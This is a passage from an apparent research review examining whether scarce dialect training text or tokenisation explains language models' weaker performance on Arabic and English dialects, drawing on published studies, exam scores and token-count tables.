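The data explanation combines three claims: training data contains little dialect text, models do worse in the dialects with the least text, and adding text closes the gap. The first can be true without the others. For example, a model trained on very little Moroccan Arabic might still perform well in it because it had learned Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) and French.

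### How much dialect text training collections contain

*Jais 2* gives one of the few published counts of dialect text in training data. The developers trained their models on 624 billion Arabic tokens, including about 600 million tokens, or one in a thousand, of dialect text that they had collected under close supervision. This text covers 17 varieties, mainly Moroccan, Egyptian, Gulf, Iraqi and Emirati. The share was even lower in an older model, ARBERT. According to *ARBERT & MARBERT* (2021), its training text had 6.5 billion tokens, of which 3.8 million, or about one in 1,700, came from a collection labelled Egyptian. But ARBERT was meant for MSA, so its developers had little reason to look for dialect.

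The Jais-2 figure is a minimum, because the other 623 billion Arabic tokens must also contain some dialect, though the developers give no count. If 1% of them were dialect, that would add about 6 billion tokens, ten times the collected amount. The developers also trained the models on their specialised Arabic collections again after the main pre-training, so they probably used the dialect text more than once.

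Counting the rest would be difficult because a program would have to label every document, and such programs often confuse dialects or have no label for them. Some dialect text also isn't in Arabic script. *Nile-Chat* (Shang, Abdine and colleagues, 2025) points out that many Egyptians write their dialect in Latin letters and numerals, as in *7aga* for *ḥāga* ("thing").

Shang and colleagues nevertheless collected 1.15 billion words of Egyptian Arabic, nearly twice the size of the Jais-2 dialect collection even if each token in that collection is counted as a whole word. Dialect text is therefore scarce compared with MSA, but part of the scarcity depends on how hard developers look for dialect text. The largest source was transcripts of audio and video, with 829 million words. Another 439 million came from the Egyptian part of FineWeb-2, a public collection of web pages, and 201 million from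 Egyptian forums. The paper's listed sources add up to about 1.6 billion words, so the researchers presumably left some of the text out.

Word counts can also overstate how useful a collection is. The Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia has about 80 million words on 1.6 million pages, an average of only 50 words per page, and Shang and colleagues found far too many articles about astronomy. Text from a country may also not be in its dialect. *NileChat* (El Mekki, Atou and colleagues, 2025) used about 2.3 million news articles from Egypt and Morocco for a model of Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, but all the articles were in MSA.

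The developers of the leading commercial models don't publish how much dialect text they use. Altakrori and colleagues did not compare individual models in their exam study, partly because information about training data was lacking. The first claim is therefore well supported as a statement about proportions, but nobody outside the companies knows how many words of dialect a model like GPT-5 was trained on.

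### Do models do worse where text is scarcer?

In the broadest attempt to find out what predicts the gap, Kantharuban and colleagues (2023) tested translation systems on 30 dialects of seven languages and speech recognition systems on 33 dialects, also of seven languages. They did not test chatbots. For translation, they expressed each dialect's BLEU score as a percentage of that of the language's best-served variety. They then checked whether these results correlated with the number of speakers, their wealth and living standards, and the dialect's similarity to the best-served variety.

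In the table below, a positive number always means better performance, so the signs for speech recognition are the reverse of the published ones. An asterisk marks a statistically significant correlation.

| Property | Translation into dialect | Translation into English | Speech, multilingual systems | Speech, single-language systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar vocabulary | 0.48* | 0.69* | 0.70* | 0.57* |
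| Similar vowels | | | 0.49* | 0.63* |
| Population | 0.04 | −0.13 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Total GDP | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| GDP per person | 0.16 | 0.31* | −0.44* | −0.16 |
| Human Development Index | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.23 | −0.09 |

Similarity was the only consistent predictor. Higher wealth per person was associated with better translation into English but worse speech recognition, and population predicted little. Based on the squared correlations, similar vocabulary accounts for 23% of the variation in translation into a dialect and 48% in translation into English. Kantharuban and colleagues write that the link is stronger for translation into the dialect, but in their own figures it is stronger for translation into English.

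None of these properties measures the amount of training text. Kantharuban and colleagues infer that the systems had seen very little dialect, and so did well on a dialect if it resembled the variety they had been trained on. That is plausible, but it makes the effects of distance and training data hard to separate. Suppose a model has read a billion words of a standard variety and a million words of each of two dialects. One dialect shares 70% of its vocabulary with the standard and the other shares 40%. The model will know more words of the first dialect, although it has read the same amount of both. Someone who saw only the scores might wrongly conclude that the first dialect had more training text.

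For translation into a dialect, part of the correlation may come from how the output is scored. Kantharuban and colleagues note that the systems often produced the standard variety regardless of which variety the user wanted. When they do, BLEU mostly reflects how close the dialect is to the standard, as with Jon and colleagues' requests for "Arabic".

The number of people who speak a dialect correlates only weakly with how well models perform on it. This is not much evidence against scarce training text as the explanation, because speakers in many of these communities write mostly in the standard variety, so a larger population does not necessarily produce more dialect text.

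Kantharuban and colleagues also found larger gaps in stronger translation systems. Two Mandarin varieties scored about the same in Meta's NLLB and the University of Helsinki's OpusMT, but differed significantly in Google's system, which was better at Mandarin overall. They conclude that more training data makes the dialect gap worse. But the three systems also differ in size and design, and a system that translates everything badly can show only a small gap. If the extra data was mostly in the standard variety, the data explanation would also predict a larger gap.

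The pattern did not appear in speech recognition, where OpenAI's Whisper had both the worst results and the largest differences between dialects. It also did not appear on Arabic exam questions, where the two Jais-2 models had almost the same raw gap although the larger one is much stronger.

### Adding dialect text to translation systems

Kantharuban and colleagues tested the third claim directly by training NLLB and OpusMT further on Low German and Vernacular Malay, the everyday form of Malay. They used thirty amounts of dialect text. For each amount, they drew three samples and trained on each sample three times, for a total of 270 runs per curve. This repetition guards against mistaking a lucky sample for an effect of the amount of text.

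Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that the amount of text needed for one system or language does not predict the amount needed for another. OpusMT improved quickly in Vernacular Malay with a little text, while NLLB hardly improved with the same text. Training OpusMT on Low German improved its translations into English, but its translations into Low German remained poor. In some cases a small amount of text closed the gap completely.

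The kind of data also matters. When the researchers trained speech systems further on recordings of people reading aloud in Bengali, Georgian and Tamil, the systems got better at recognizing read speech but hardly improved on conversation, and Whisper sometimes got worse at it. Both kinds of speech came from speakers of the same dialect, so more data in a language, even from the right dialect, may not help if it is the wrong kind of speech.

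### A model trained on Moroccan text

The exam scores reported by Altakrori and colleagues can help separate the effect of a dialect's distance from MSA from the effect of scarce training data. Of the five dialects they tested, Moroccan shares the fewest words with MSA, and 16 of the 19 models scored lowest on it. Two of the exceptions, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 4B, scored not far above chance in any form of Arabic. The third, NileChat-3B, scored 52.8% in Moroccan, higher than in Saudi (51.8%) and Syrian (51.0%).

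El Mekki and colleagues built NileChat-3B for Egypt and Morocco. They continued pre-training Qwen2.5-3B, a general model, on a mixture of 98.6 billion words. A larger model, Command R+, generated much of the dialect text by translating 5.5 million English educational texts into both countries' dialects and writing stories, reviews, conversations, essays and blog posts about local life. The mixture also contained existing dialect text, MSA, English, French, mathematics and code. Finally, they post-trained the model on instructions in both dialects.

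If this training helped because of the dialect text, NileChat-3B should have smaller gaps than other models in Egyptian and Moroccan, but not in the other three dialects. The next table compares its raw gaps to MSA with the average for the 15 other models that scored above 40% in MSA. Their average MSA score was 54.9%, close to NileChat-3B's 55.6%, so a low MSA score does not explain its smaller gaps.

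| Dialect | In NileChat-3B's dialect training | Gap, NileChat-3B | Gap, 15 other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moroccan | Yes | 2.8 points | 7.8 points |
| Egyptian | Yes | 1.3 points | 3.2 points |
| Syrian | No | 4.6 points | 5.6 points |
| Emirati | No | 1.9 points | 2.2 points |
| Saudi | No | 3.8 points | 3.9 points |

NileChat-3B's Moroccan gap is five points smaller than the average, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The smallest Moroccan gap among the 15 other models was 6.7 points, and NileChat-3B was close to average in the three dialects that El Mekki and colleagues did not target.

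The translation experiment supports the same conclusion. Translating the Moroccan questions into English raised the models' average accuracy by 5.0 points but lowered NileChat-3B's by 2.0. Translating them into MSA raised the average by 1.1 points and lowered NileChat-3B's accuracy by 3.7, the largest loss of any model in any dialect. NileChat-3B had evidently learned to read Moroccan well enough that it did better with the original questions than with imperfect translations. Yet it labelled only 7.7% of the Moroccan questions as Moroccan.

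The models being compared still differ in many ways. The educational texts covered subjects such as history, medicine and biology, so NileChat-3B was trained on exam subjects in Moroccan, not just on the dialect. Those texts were also close to MSA, with an average dialectness of only 0.32 in Moroccan and 0.45 in Egyptian, because Command R+ kept many scientific terms in MSA. The exam questions are similarly technical, so the training probably suited this test better than it would messages between friends.

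El Mekki and colleagues' own tests support the finding. On Belebele, the reading test, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B answered 51.3% of questions correctly in Egyptian and 41.4% in Moroccan. NileChat-3B scored 72.7% and 70.3%, so the difference between the two dialects shrank from about ten points to two. The researchers report no MSA score for this test, so the change in the gap between MSA and the dialects is unknown.

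In the same test, three models got identical scores below chance in both dialects. Of the other 13, 11 did better in Egyptian. The two that did better in Moroccan were the Atlas-Chat models, which Shang's team had specialised in that dialect. The smaller one scored 55.7% in Moroccan and 50.6% in Egyptian, and the larger one scored 74.1% and 70.3%. Moroccan is therefore not harder for every model, even though it is further from MSA.

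A small proportion of dialect text seems to have much less effect. Moroccan was prominent in Jais-2's dialect collection, but it was the lowest-scoring dialect for both Jais-2 models, 6.0 points below MSA for the 8B model and 5.7 for the 70B. These gaps are smaller than the average of 7.8 points but about twice NileChat-3B's. The collection made up only a thousandth of the Arabic training text, and it may have contained little about exam subjects.

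Adding more training text also brings diminishing returns. El Mekki and colleagues tracked NileChat-3B's results on Belebele and translation during pre-training. The scores rose sharply over the first 10 billion tokens, then slowly, and levelled off at around 60 billion. These counts include all the languages in the mixture, so the early gains came from fewer than 10 billion tokens of dialect text.

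### Does Egyptian training narrow the Egyptian gap?

Despite the similar name, Nile-Chat is a separate family of models. Shang and colleagues made Nile-Chat 4B and 12B by continuing the pre-training of the Gemma 3 base models on their Egyptian collection, then post-training them on 1.85 million instructions, largely in Egyptian. Altakrori and colleagues tested both, as well as the versions of Gemma 3 that Google had post-trained itself:

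| Model | MSA | Egyptian | Raw gap | Other four dialects | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 44.1% | 41.0% | 3.1 points | 39.6% | 54.6% |
| Nile-Chat 4B | 49.5% | 48.3% | 1.2 points | 45.6% | 59.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 62.6% | 61.5% | 1.1 points | 58.0% | 73.7% |
| Nile-Chat 12B | 63.8% | 61.9% | 1.9 points | 59.5% | 72.8% |

The smaller Nile-Chat model scored 7.3 points higher than Gemma in Egyptian, but it also scored 5.4 points higher in MSA, about 6 in the other dialects and 4.7 in English. Egyptian text is very unlikely to have improved its English, so the two models' different post-training more likely explains most of the increase.

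At 12B, the Egyptian gap was larger in Nile-Chat than in Gemma, because Nile-Chat improved on Gemma less in Egyptian than in MSA. Neither of the observed changes in the gap, 1.9 and 0.8 points, is reliable. If a fifth of the answers changed between MSA and Egyptian, each gap would have a margin of error of about 1.6 points, and the difference between two gaps would have a margin of about 2.2 points.

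This doesn't show that Egyptian text is useless, because Gemma 3 12B was only 1.1 points worse in Egyptian than in MSA to begin with, which left almost no gap to close. The Moroccan gap was much larger, at 8.3 points in Gemma, and it was still 8.0 points in Nile-Chat after the Egyptian training. That training therefore did little to help specifically with Moroccan.

Egyptian Arabic written in Latin letters is a better test of the data explanation, because the script changes while the dialect stays the same. Shang and colleagues made sure that about a quarter of their training data was in Latin script. They then tested models on everyday physical reasoning in both scripts, with two options per question, so guessing would score 50%.

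| Model | Arabic letters | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.3% | 52.8% |
| Nile-Chat 4B | 67.3% | 65.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.0% | 53.1% |
| Nile-Chat 12B | 70.7% | 65.1% |

Thirteen models from other developers, including both versions of Gemma, scored between 51.7% and 53.8% in Latin letters, barely better than guessing, and between 56.5% and 66.1% in Arabic letters. The difference between the scripts was much smaller for the Nile-Chat models. However, Shang and colleagues used Claude models to produce both the Latin-script tests and much of the Latin-script training text, so Nile-Chat was trained on spellings like those in the test. People's own spellings vary more, so the benefit would probably be smaller with real messages.

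Writing also improved far more than exam results. On short translations between Egyptian, MSA and English, Gemma 3 12B scored 5.2 BLEU and Nile-Chat 12B scored 32.2. Shang and colleagues had trained Nile-Chat on other sentences from the same translation collections, which gave it an advantage. The contrast with the exam scores still makes sense, because Gemma could already read Egyptian about as well as MSA and mainly needed training in when and how to write it.

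### A few thousand Saudi examples

*Saudi-Dialect-ALLaM* (Barmandah, 2025) is the clearest example of how little text it takes to change a model's writing. Barmandah compiled 5,466 instructions with artificially generated answers, half in Hijazi and half in Najdi, and used 80% of them to train ALLaM 7B further. The training changed only a small set of added parameters. Barmandah trained two versions, one with a label naming the dialect on each instruction and one without.

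A classifier then judged the models' answers to test instructions from the same dataset:

| Model | Answers labelled Gulf Arabic | Average probability of MSA |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B before training | 48.0% | 32.6% |
| Trained without dialect labels | 80.5% | 9.3% |
| Trained with dialect labels | 84.2% | 6.2% |

About 4,400 examples are too few to teach a model a whole dialect, so training on them must mostly have brought out an ability ALLaM already had, as the steering vectors did. If so, ALLaM lacked examples showing that an assistant may answer in dialect more than it lacked pre-training text.

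The size of the improvement is uncertain. Barmandah counted every answer that the classifier labelled as Gulf Arabic as Saudi, so the score does not separate Saudi from Kuwaiti, or Hijazi from Najdi. The classifier also applied the Gulf label too readily. It labelled 67.9% of the answers from another model, AceGPT 8B, as Gulf Arabic, but native Saudi speakers gave that model only 28.7% for correct dialect. They gave the two trained versions of ALLaM 68.8% and 66.9%, which is good evidence that these write better Saudi than AceGPT does. The speakers did not rate ALLaM before training, so their scores do not show how much the training improved it.

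The answers also became much more alike. Their similarity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.02 before training to 0.66 in the version with labels. The model may have learned a limited set of Saudi phrases and repeated them across its answers. Barmandah has not released the dataset or the trained models, so other researchers cannot check this.

### The same text in different models

AMIYA ("Arabic Modeling In Your Accent"), a 2026 competition in adapting models to Arabic dialects, had a track in which entrants could use only the training data provided. This makes it easier to see how much depends on the model that receives the text. Gaber, Allam and colleagues (2026), in *MBZUAI at AMIYA Shared Task 2026*, tried several open models and training methods on five dialects:

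| Dialect | Best starting model |
|---|---|
| Egyptian | ALLaM |
| Moroccan | Llama |
| Palestinian | Llama |
| Saudi | Aya |
| Syrian | Aya |

No model was the best starting point for every dialect, and ALLaM, a Saudi model, was not the best one for the Saudi dialect. This fits Kantharuban and colleagues' finding that the same text can help one system a great deal and another hardly at all. The models may have learned different amounts of each dialect beforehand, or responded differently to the training methods. If their results were close, chance could also produce different winners, so the list of best models is weak evidence of which model was already good at which dialect.

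A developer who wants to improve a dialect should therefore try the available text on two or three models before paying for more.

### How much of the gap more text could close

NileChat-3B, which was specially trained on Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic, can be used to estimate roughly how much training on a dialect narrows the gap on exam questions. In the three dialects it was not specially trained on, its gaps were on average about 0.5 points smaller than those of the other models. After subtracting this general advantage, training accounts for about 4.6 points of the 7.8-point gap in Moroccan and 1.4 points of the 3.2-point gap in Egyptian. This suggests that training on a dialect removes roughly half of the gap.

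The estimate comes from one small model, and it may be too high because that model's training also covered exam subjects in dialect. It could be too low if human-written text works better as training data than text generated by Command R+. The estimate also doesn't cover the largest commercial models, which may already have been trained on so much dialect text that adding more would make little difference.

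Scarce training text therefore explains an important part of the gap, especially in Moroccan and in Egyptian written in Latin letters. But adding text does not always narrow the gap. Extra Egyptian text did not reliably narrow a gap that was already small, and the speech systems trained on the wrong kind of text sometimes got worse.

A better experiment would start with several copies of one base model. Researchers would continue pre-training some copies on increasing amounts of Moroccan text and others on the same texts in MSA. They would then give all copies identical post-training and the same parallel test. If the Moroccan gap shrank only in the copies trained on Moroccan text, the dialect text would be the cause, because the MSA copies would have been trained on the same facts. Repeating the experiment with a second base model would show whether the amount of text needed depends on the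 model's earlier training.

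## Does tokenisation explain the gap?

The other common explanation for the gap is unfavourable tokenisation. Anyone can run a tokeniser to check whether a dialect takes more tokens than the standard variety. It is harder to establish whether the extra tokens cause the gap, because the affected words are usually also rare in the model's training text.

### How frequent sequences become tokens

A small example shows why byte-pair encoding leaves rare spellings in pieces. Take an invented collection with only three different words. It contains قلب (*qalb*, "heart") 100 times, قلبي (*qalbī*, "my heart") 30 times and ألب (*ʾalb*, "heart" as people in Beirut pronounce it) twice. Arabic writing normally leaves out short vowels, so the tokeniser starts from the letters q-l-b, q-l-b-y and ʾ-l-b:

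| Step | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | l + b | 132 | lb |
| 2 | q + lb | 130 | qlb |
| 3 | qlb + y | 30 | qlby |

If the developer stops here, *qalb* and *qalbī* are one token each, while *ʾalb* is two, ʾ and lb. One more join would make *ʾalb* a single token. But in a real collection, a huge number of pairs occur more than twice and would be joined first, and the vocabulary holds only about 32,000 tokens in Phi-3.5 and 256,000 in Gemma.

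Many tokenisers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, rather than from letters. An English letter takes one byte and an Arabic letter takes two, so in the worst case the tokeniser splits an Arabic word into two tokens per letter.

Most tokenisers also split text into words before counting pairs, and they never join units across a split. Some also separate letters from digits, so a spelling like "2day" can never become a single token, as *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* points out. The same would apply to *7aga*, the Latin-letter spelling of Egyptian *ḥāga* ("thing"), however often Egyptians write it.

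### Three measures and a worked sentence

Researchers use three measures to compare how tokenisers and models process different varieties:

fertility = number of tokens / number of words

tokenisation parity = tokens for a sentence / tokens for the same sentence in the reference variety

information parity = −log *p*(sentence in the reference variety) / −log *p*(the same sentence in the other variety)

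The last formula sums the pre-training penalty over the whole sentence instead of averaging it. The total is higher when the model assigns the sentence a lower probability. An information parity below 1 therefore means that the sentence is harder for the model to predict than its counterpart in the reference variety.

The next table applies the measures to "I want to tell you something very good". The word counts are real, but the token counts and penalties are invented.

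| | English | MSA | Egyptian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Tokens | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Fertility | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Tokenisation parity with English | 1 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| Tokenisation parity with MSA | | 1 | 1.11 |
| Total penalty | 24 | 36 | 48 |
| Information parity with English | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Information parity with MSA | | 1 | 0.75 |

The Egyptian sentence here has a third more tokens per word than the MSA one, but only 11% more tokens in total because it has fewer words. Tokenisation parity is therefore the better measure of how many extra tokens the dialect needs. The result also depends on the reference language. The Egyptian sentence takes 25% more tokens than the English one, but half of that excess is already present in MSA and so isn't due to dialect.

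Some studies use the term "premium", which has two definitions. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) uses it to mean tokenisation parity, while *The African Language Tax* (2026) uses it to mean one fertility divided by another. In the example, the Egyptian premium over MSA would be 1.11 by the first definition and 1.33 by the second.

### Longer input and poorer understanding

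Companies usually charge by the token, so extra tokens raise the price however well the model understands the text. They also take more memory and use up more of the context window, the maximum amount of text that a model can process at once. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found that Arabic took fewer extra tokens with GPT-4o's tokeniser than with those of two open models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. People who run an open model on their own computer to avoid fees may therefore need more memory for the same text.

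*The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that doubling the number of tokens doubles the price of using a model and quadruples the cost of training one. The training estimate is probably too high. The computation for attention, which relates each token to the others, grows with the square of a text's length, but the rest of the computation grows only in proportion to length. Developers also usually cut training text into sequences of a fixed length, so doubling the tokens mostly doubles the number of sequences rather than their length.

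Extra tokens may not lead to poorer understanding. A model that has often seen "doin" split into "do" and "in" could learn what the combination means. *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* suggests that smaller tokens might even help a model recognise a dialect or an author, by making it easier to tell the ending "in" from "ing".

### Correlations between languages

The most direct evidence for the tokenisation explanation comes from Kanjirangat, Samardžić and colleagues (2025). In *Tokenization and Representation Biases in Multilingual Models on Dialectal NLP Tasks*, they measured tokenisation parity and information parity with English on translated Wikipedia sentences. They then checked whether these measures correlated with the scores of three models, each fine-tuned for three tasks. If uneven tokenisation hurts performance, scores should correlate negatively with tokenisation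 parity, while the expected correlation with information parity is positive.

| Task | Model | Correlation with tokenisation parity | Correlation with information parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive question answering | mBERT | −0.94 | |
| | Phi-3.5 | −0.83 | 0.62 |
| | Llama 3.2 | −0.53 | 0.10 |
| Topic classification | mBERT | −0.61 | |
| | Phi-3.5 | −0.68 | 0.81 |
| | Llama 3.2 | −0.72 | 0.69 |
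| Dialect identification | mBERT | 0.48 | |
| | Phi-3.5 | 0.64 | −0.41 |
| | Llama 3.2 | −0.38 | 0.27 |

Tokenisation parity predicted results better than information parity did in extractive question answering, where the model has to find the answer in a passage and copy it. This may be because the model has to mark exactly where the answer starts and ends. Kanjirangat and colleagues conclude that information parity is the better predictor for tasks that depend on meaning, such as topic classification. That was true for Phi-3.5, but tokenisation parity was a slightly better predictor for Llama 3.2.

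In dialect identification, mBERT and Phi-3.5 did better where their tokenisers split the text into more tokens. Kanjirangat and colleagues suggest that small pieces can expose the spellings and endings that distinguish dialects, even if the model has not learned what the pieces mean.

However, these correlations are based much more on comparisons between languages than between dialects. The topic classification test covers 29 languages, from Dutch to Malayalam, and no regional dialects. Within groups of similar languages, the pattern often disappears or reverses. For instance, among eight well-resourced languages in Latin script, Phi-3.5 tended to do better on those that took more tokens (a correlation of 0.87).

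The question-answering test does include dialects, with 24 varieties of English, Arabic, Korean, Bengali and Swahili. But the languages with measured parity include Standard Arabic and no Arabic dialect, so all seven Arabic varieties presumably share one parity value. Their results are also nearly the same. Llama 3.2 scored between 34.6 and 36.2 out of 100 on the Arabic varieties, and between 43.1 and 48.0 on the English ones.

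A single language can also dominate such a correlation. mBERT scored about 10 on the two Korean varieties and at least 63 on all the others, so the difference between Korean and the rest accounts for about 96% of the variation in its scores. The correlation of −0.94 therefore depends heavily on whatever caused the low Korean scores.

Kanjirangat and colleagues tested dialect identification on five datasets, each with 2 to 18 varieties to tell apart. If each dataset contributed one data point, a correlation would have to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant, and none does. The positive correlations may exist only because the dataset for Hindi and its relatives, whose script takes many tokens, was easier than the others.

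Kanjirangat and colleagues also print Llama's tokens for an Arabic sentence, and the tokens appear as strings of accented Latin letters. The letters come from how the software displays bytes, though the researchers attribute them to a bias towards Latin script in the training data. One of the strings represents the whole Arabic word *ʿalā* ("on").

Lundin and colleagues found a similar link in 16 African languages. They gave models exam questions in five subjects and, for ten models, checked whether accuracy fell as fertility rose. It did in all 50 combinations of model and subject. The decline was statistically significant in 24 of them, and in 12 after correction for the number of tests. In those 12, accuracy was 7.9 to 18.5 points lower for each additional token per word.

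The 50 results are not independent because they come from the same questions in the same languages. The published statistics are also consistent with 17 languages rather than 16. If the extra language was English, its low fertility and high scores would have made the relationship look stronger.

Lundin and colleagues point out that languages with little training text also tend to have high fertility, because the tokeniser makes fewer joins for them. They did not separate the two effects, so their results fit the data and tokenisation explanations equally well.

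Differences in fertility between languages can also be very large. The 11 tokenisers in *The African Language Tax* use 1.22 to 1.26 tokens per English word but 1.69 to 3.14 per Yoruba word. The most extreme case in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* is Shan, a language of Myanmar, which takes 19 times as many tokens as English. Script also makes a difference, since Tamasheq, a Tuareg language of the Sahara, takes far fewer tokens in Latin letters than in its own Tifinagh script.

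### English dialects that take fewer tokens

The differences between English dialects are small by comparison. Yang ran seven tokenisers on the tweets in African American English and their rewrites in standard English. The tweets averaged only 0.07 more tokens per word than the rewrites.

At the steepest rate found across languages in *The Token Tax*, 18.5 points lost per additional token per word, an extra 0.07 tokens per word would lower scores by 1.3 points. The newer models in Yang's reasoning test lost an average of 3.4 points in African American English. If the relationship between languages also held between dialects, the extra tokens would therefore account for less than half of the loss. The comparison is rough, since the token counts come from tweets and the losses from reasoning problems.

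Yang also counted the tokens in text that the Multi-VALUE program had generated by rule in five dialects, and used perplexity to measure how well models predicted it. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model would have to guess among at each step.

| Variety | Rank by number of tokens (1 = most) | Perplexity compared with the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Appalachian English | 1 | 2.1 times |
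| African American English | 2 | 3.1 times |
| Chicano English | 3 | 1.5 times |
| Standard American English | 4 | 1 |
| Indian English | 5 | 4.0 times |
| Singaporean English | 6 | 4.9 times |

Indian and Singaporean English took fewer tokens than the standard, probably because the rules leave out words such as "is" and "the". The order by token count was the same in all seven tokenisers. But Pan and colleagues found the largest accuracy losses in these two varieties. If more tokens caused the gap, models should have been more accurate in them than in the standard.

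Perplexity fits the accuracy losses much better. In Pan and colleagues' study, the five dialects rank in the same order by perplexity as by average accuracy loss, from Chicano English with the lowest to Singaporean English with the highest. But five dialects is a small sample, and the program makes more changes in some than in others, which could raise both perplexity and accuracy loss. Leaving out easily predicted words also raises the average perplexity of the tokens that remain.

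This is good evidence that the number of tokens does not explain the gap in English. Dialect speakers' words may still be split into less useful pieces. A tokeniser could split a sentence into only a few tokens, but ones that rarely appeared together in the model's training data, and counting tokens would not show this.

### Reading character by character

Researchers can test the effect of less useful pieces by splitting the same text differently, without changing the model or its vocabulary. *LangMAP* (2026) explains that a vocabulary usually allows several ways of writing the same string. With the tokens from the example above, *qalb* could be qlb, q + lb or q + l + b.

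Yang tested nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered reasoning problems in Standard and African American English, once with normal tokens and once with the text split into single characters. If normal tokenisation caused the gap, splitting both versions into characters should have narrowed it.

The accuracy gap widened in five of the nine models and narrowed in the other four, but the changes were not statistically significant. With either way of splitting the text, the models remained less certain about the next token in African American English for 93.0% of the text pairs.

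Yang writes that normal splitting "inflates the gap but does not fully account for it". The accuracy results do not support the claim that it inflates the gap, because they showed no consistent change, but they don't rule out a small effect. With 1,200 problems, each model's gap is uncertain by a couple of points, so the test could easily have missed a reduction of half a point.

The experiment also cannot remove any effects the tokeniser had during training. A single token such as "building" has its own list of numbers, which training can adjust to that word's meaning. The pieces of "buildin'" also occur in many unrelated words, so the model might learn less from each occurrence of "buildin'".

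If so, the model would have learned less about "buildin'" during training, and splitting the word into letters afterwards would not make up for that. The model may also combine the letters into a word it has learned and then process it much as usual. Yang used a method by Zheng and colleagues, who had found that models keep most of their normal behaviour when text is split in unusual ways.

| Possible cause of the gap | What should happen with single characters |
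|---|---|
| The model struggles with the pieces while reading a question | The gap narrows |
| The pieces made the dialect harder to learn in training | The gap remains |
| The training text contained too little dialect | The gap remains |

The result therefore counts against only the first cause. Yang acknowledges that the study involved no model training and so cannot show when the disparities arose.

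### Token counts for Arabic dialects

Arabic dialects differ more from their standard than English ones do, so tokenisation could matter more. *The Algorithmic Unconscious* (2026) offers a small parallel count, based on ten sentences in English, MSA and Moroccan:

| Tokeniser | English | MSA | Moroccan | Parity of Moroccan with MSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.1 tokens | 11.5 tokens | 11.3 tokens | 0.98 |
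| Mistral 7B | 8.4 tokens | 33.1 tokens | 29.1 tokens | 0.88 |

Moroccan took slightly fewer tokens than MSA, although it was the dialect in which models lost the most accuracy on the exam questions. Token counts differed far more between tokenisers than between MSA and Moroccan.

Ten sentences are too few for a firm conclusion, and translation choices can affect the result. In one sentence, the MSA version translates "tokenisation" as four words meaning "the process of dividing into symbols", while the Moroccan version uses a single word borrowed from French.

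Alakeel, Qwaider and colleagues (2026), in *Morphemes Without Borders*, counted tokens in much more text, about 293,000 words of MSA and 128,000 of Egyptian. All seven tokenisers had lower fertility in Egyptian. But the texts were not parallel. The MSA text is formal writing, whereas the Egyptian text is from telephone conversations, in which people tend to use shorter and more common words.

The words also differ in structure. In both collections, language experts had marked the parts of each word, such as the attached "my" in *qalbī* ("my heart"). There were 1.80 parts per word in MSA and 1.57 in Egyptian. Dividing the published token counts by the number of parts gives a different result:

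| Tokeniser | Tokens per word, MSA | Tokens per word, Egyptian | Tokens per part, MSA | Tokens per part, Egyptian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 1.24 | 1.23 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 | 1.69 | 0.98 | 1.08 |
| Fanar | 1.91 | 1.77 | 1.07 | 1.13 |
| Cohere | 1.92 | 1.84 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Qwen 3 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| Llama 3 | 2.15 | 1.94 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4 | 4.01 | 3.33 | 2.23 | 2.12 |

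Egyptian takes 3% to 14% more tokens per part than MSA in every tokeniser except GPT-4's. Neither calculation settles whether Egyptian is at a disadvantage, because the conversations and the formal texts cover different topics. The MADAR sentences or the translated exam questions would give much better figures, and counting their tokens doesn't require running a model.

Alakeel and colleagues also tested whether models with a better tokeniser are better at forming Arabic words. Arabic builds many words by fitting a root into a pattern. For example, the root k-t-b ("write") and the pattern *mafʿūl* give *maktūb* ("written"). The models had to do this with real roots and with invented ones, which they could not have memorised.

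| Model | Tokens per word, MSA | Correct with real roots | Correct with invented roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 1.24 | 66.9% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| Fanar | 1.91 | 56.9% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3 | 2.15 | 26.2% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4 | 4.01 | 94.6% | 92.0% |

GPT-4's tokeniser splits Arabic almost into single letters, yet GPT-4 came second of the seven models. A model can evidently learn a great deal about Arabic words from very small pieces. Small pieces may even have helped here, because the task is to rearrange letters. But GPT-4 also differs from the open models in its size and training, and some of the weaker models had trouble following the instructions. Alakeel and colleagues therefore warn against drawing causal conclusions and call for controlled experiments.

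Developers can greatly reduce the number of tokens by fitting a tokeniser to Arabic. *Arabic Stable LM* (2024) compared several Arabic models and found the lowest fertility in Jais, whose developers built its tokeniser from scratch on Arabic text. AceGPT, which took over the mostly English vocabulary of Llama 2, had the highest fertility, and Arabic Stable LM had the second highest. Arabic Stable LM also had the smallest raw dialect gap in the exam study, but because it scored low in MSA, this is weak evidence against tokenisation as an explanation.

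### Models that differ only in their tokeniser

To find out how a tokeniser affects training, researchers have to train models that differ only in their tokeniser. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) did this with 14 models of about a billion parameters each. The models had the same design, were trained on the same mixture of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi text, and began with the same values for any tokens they shared.

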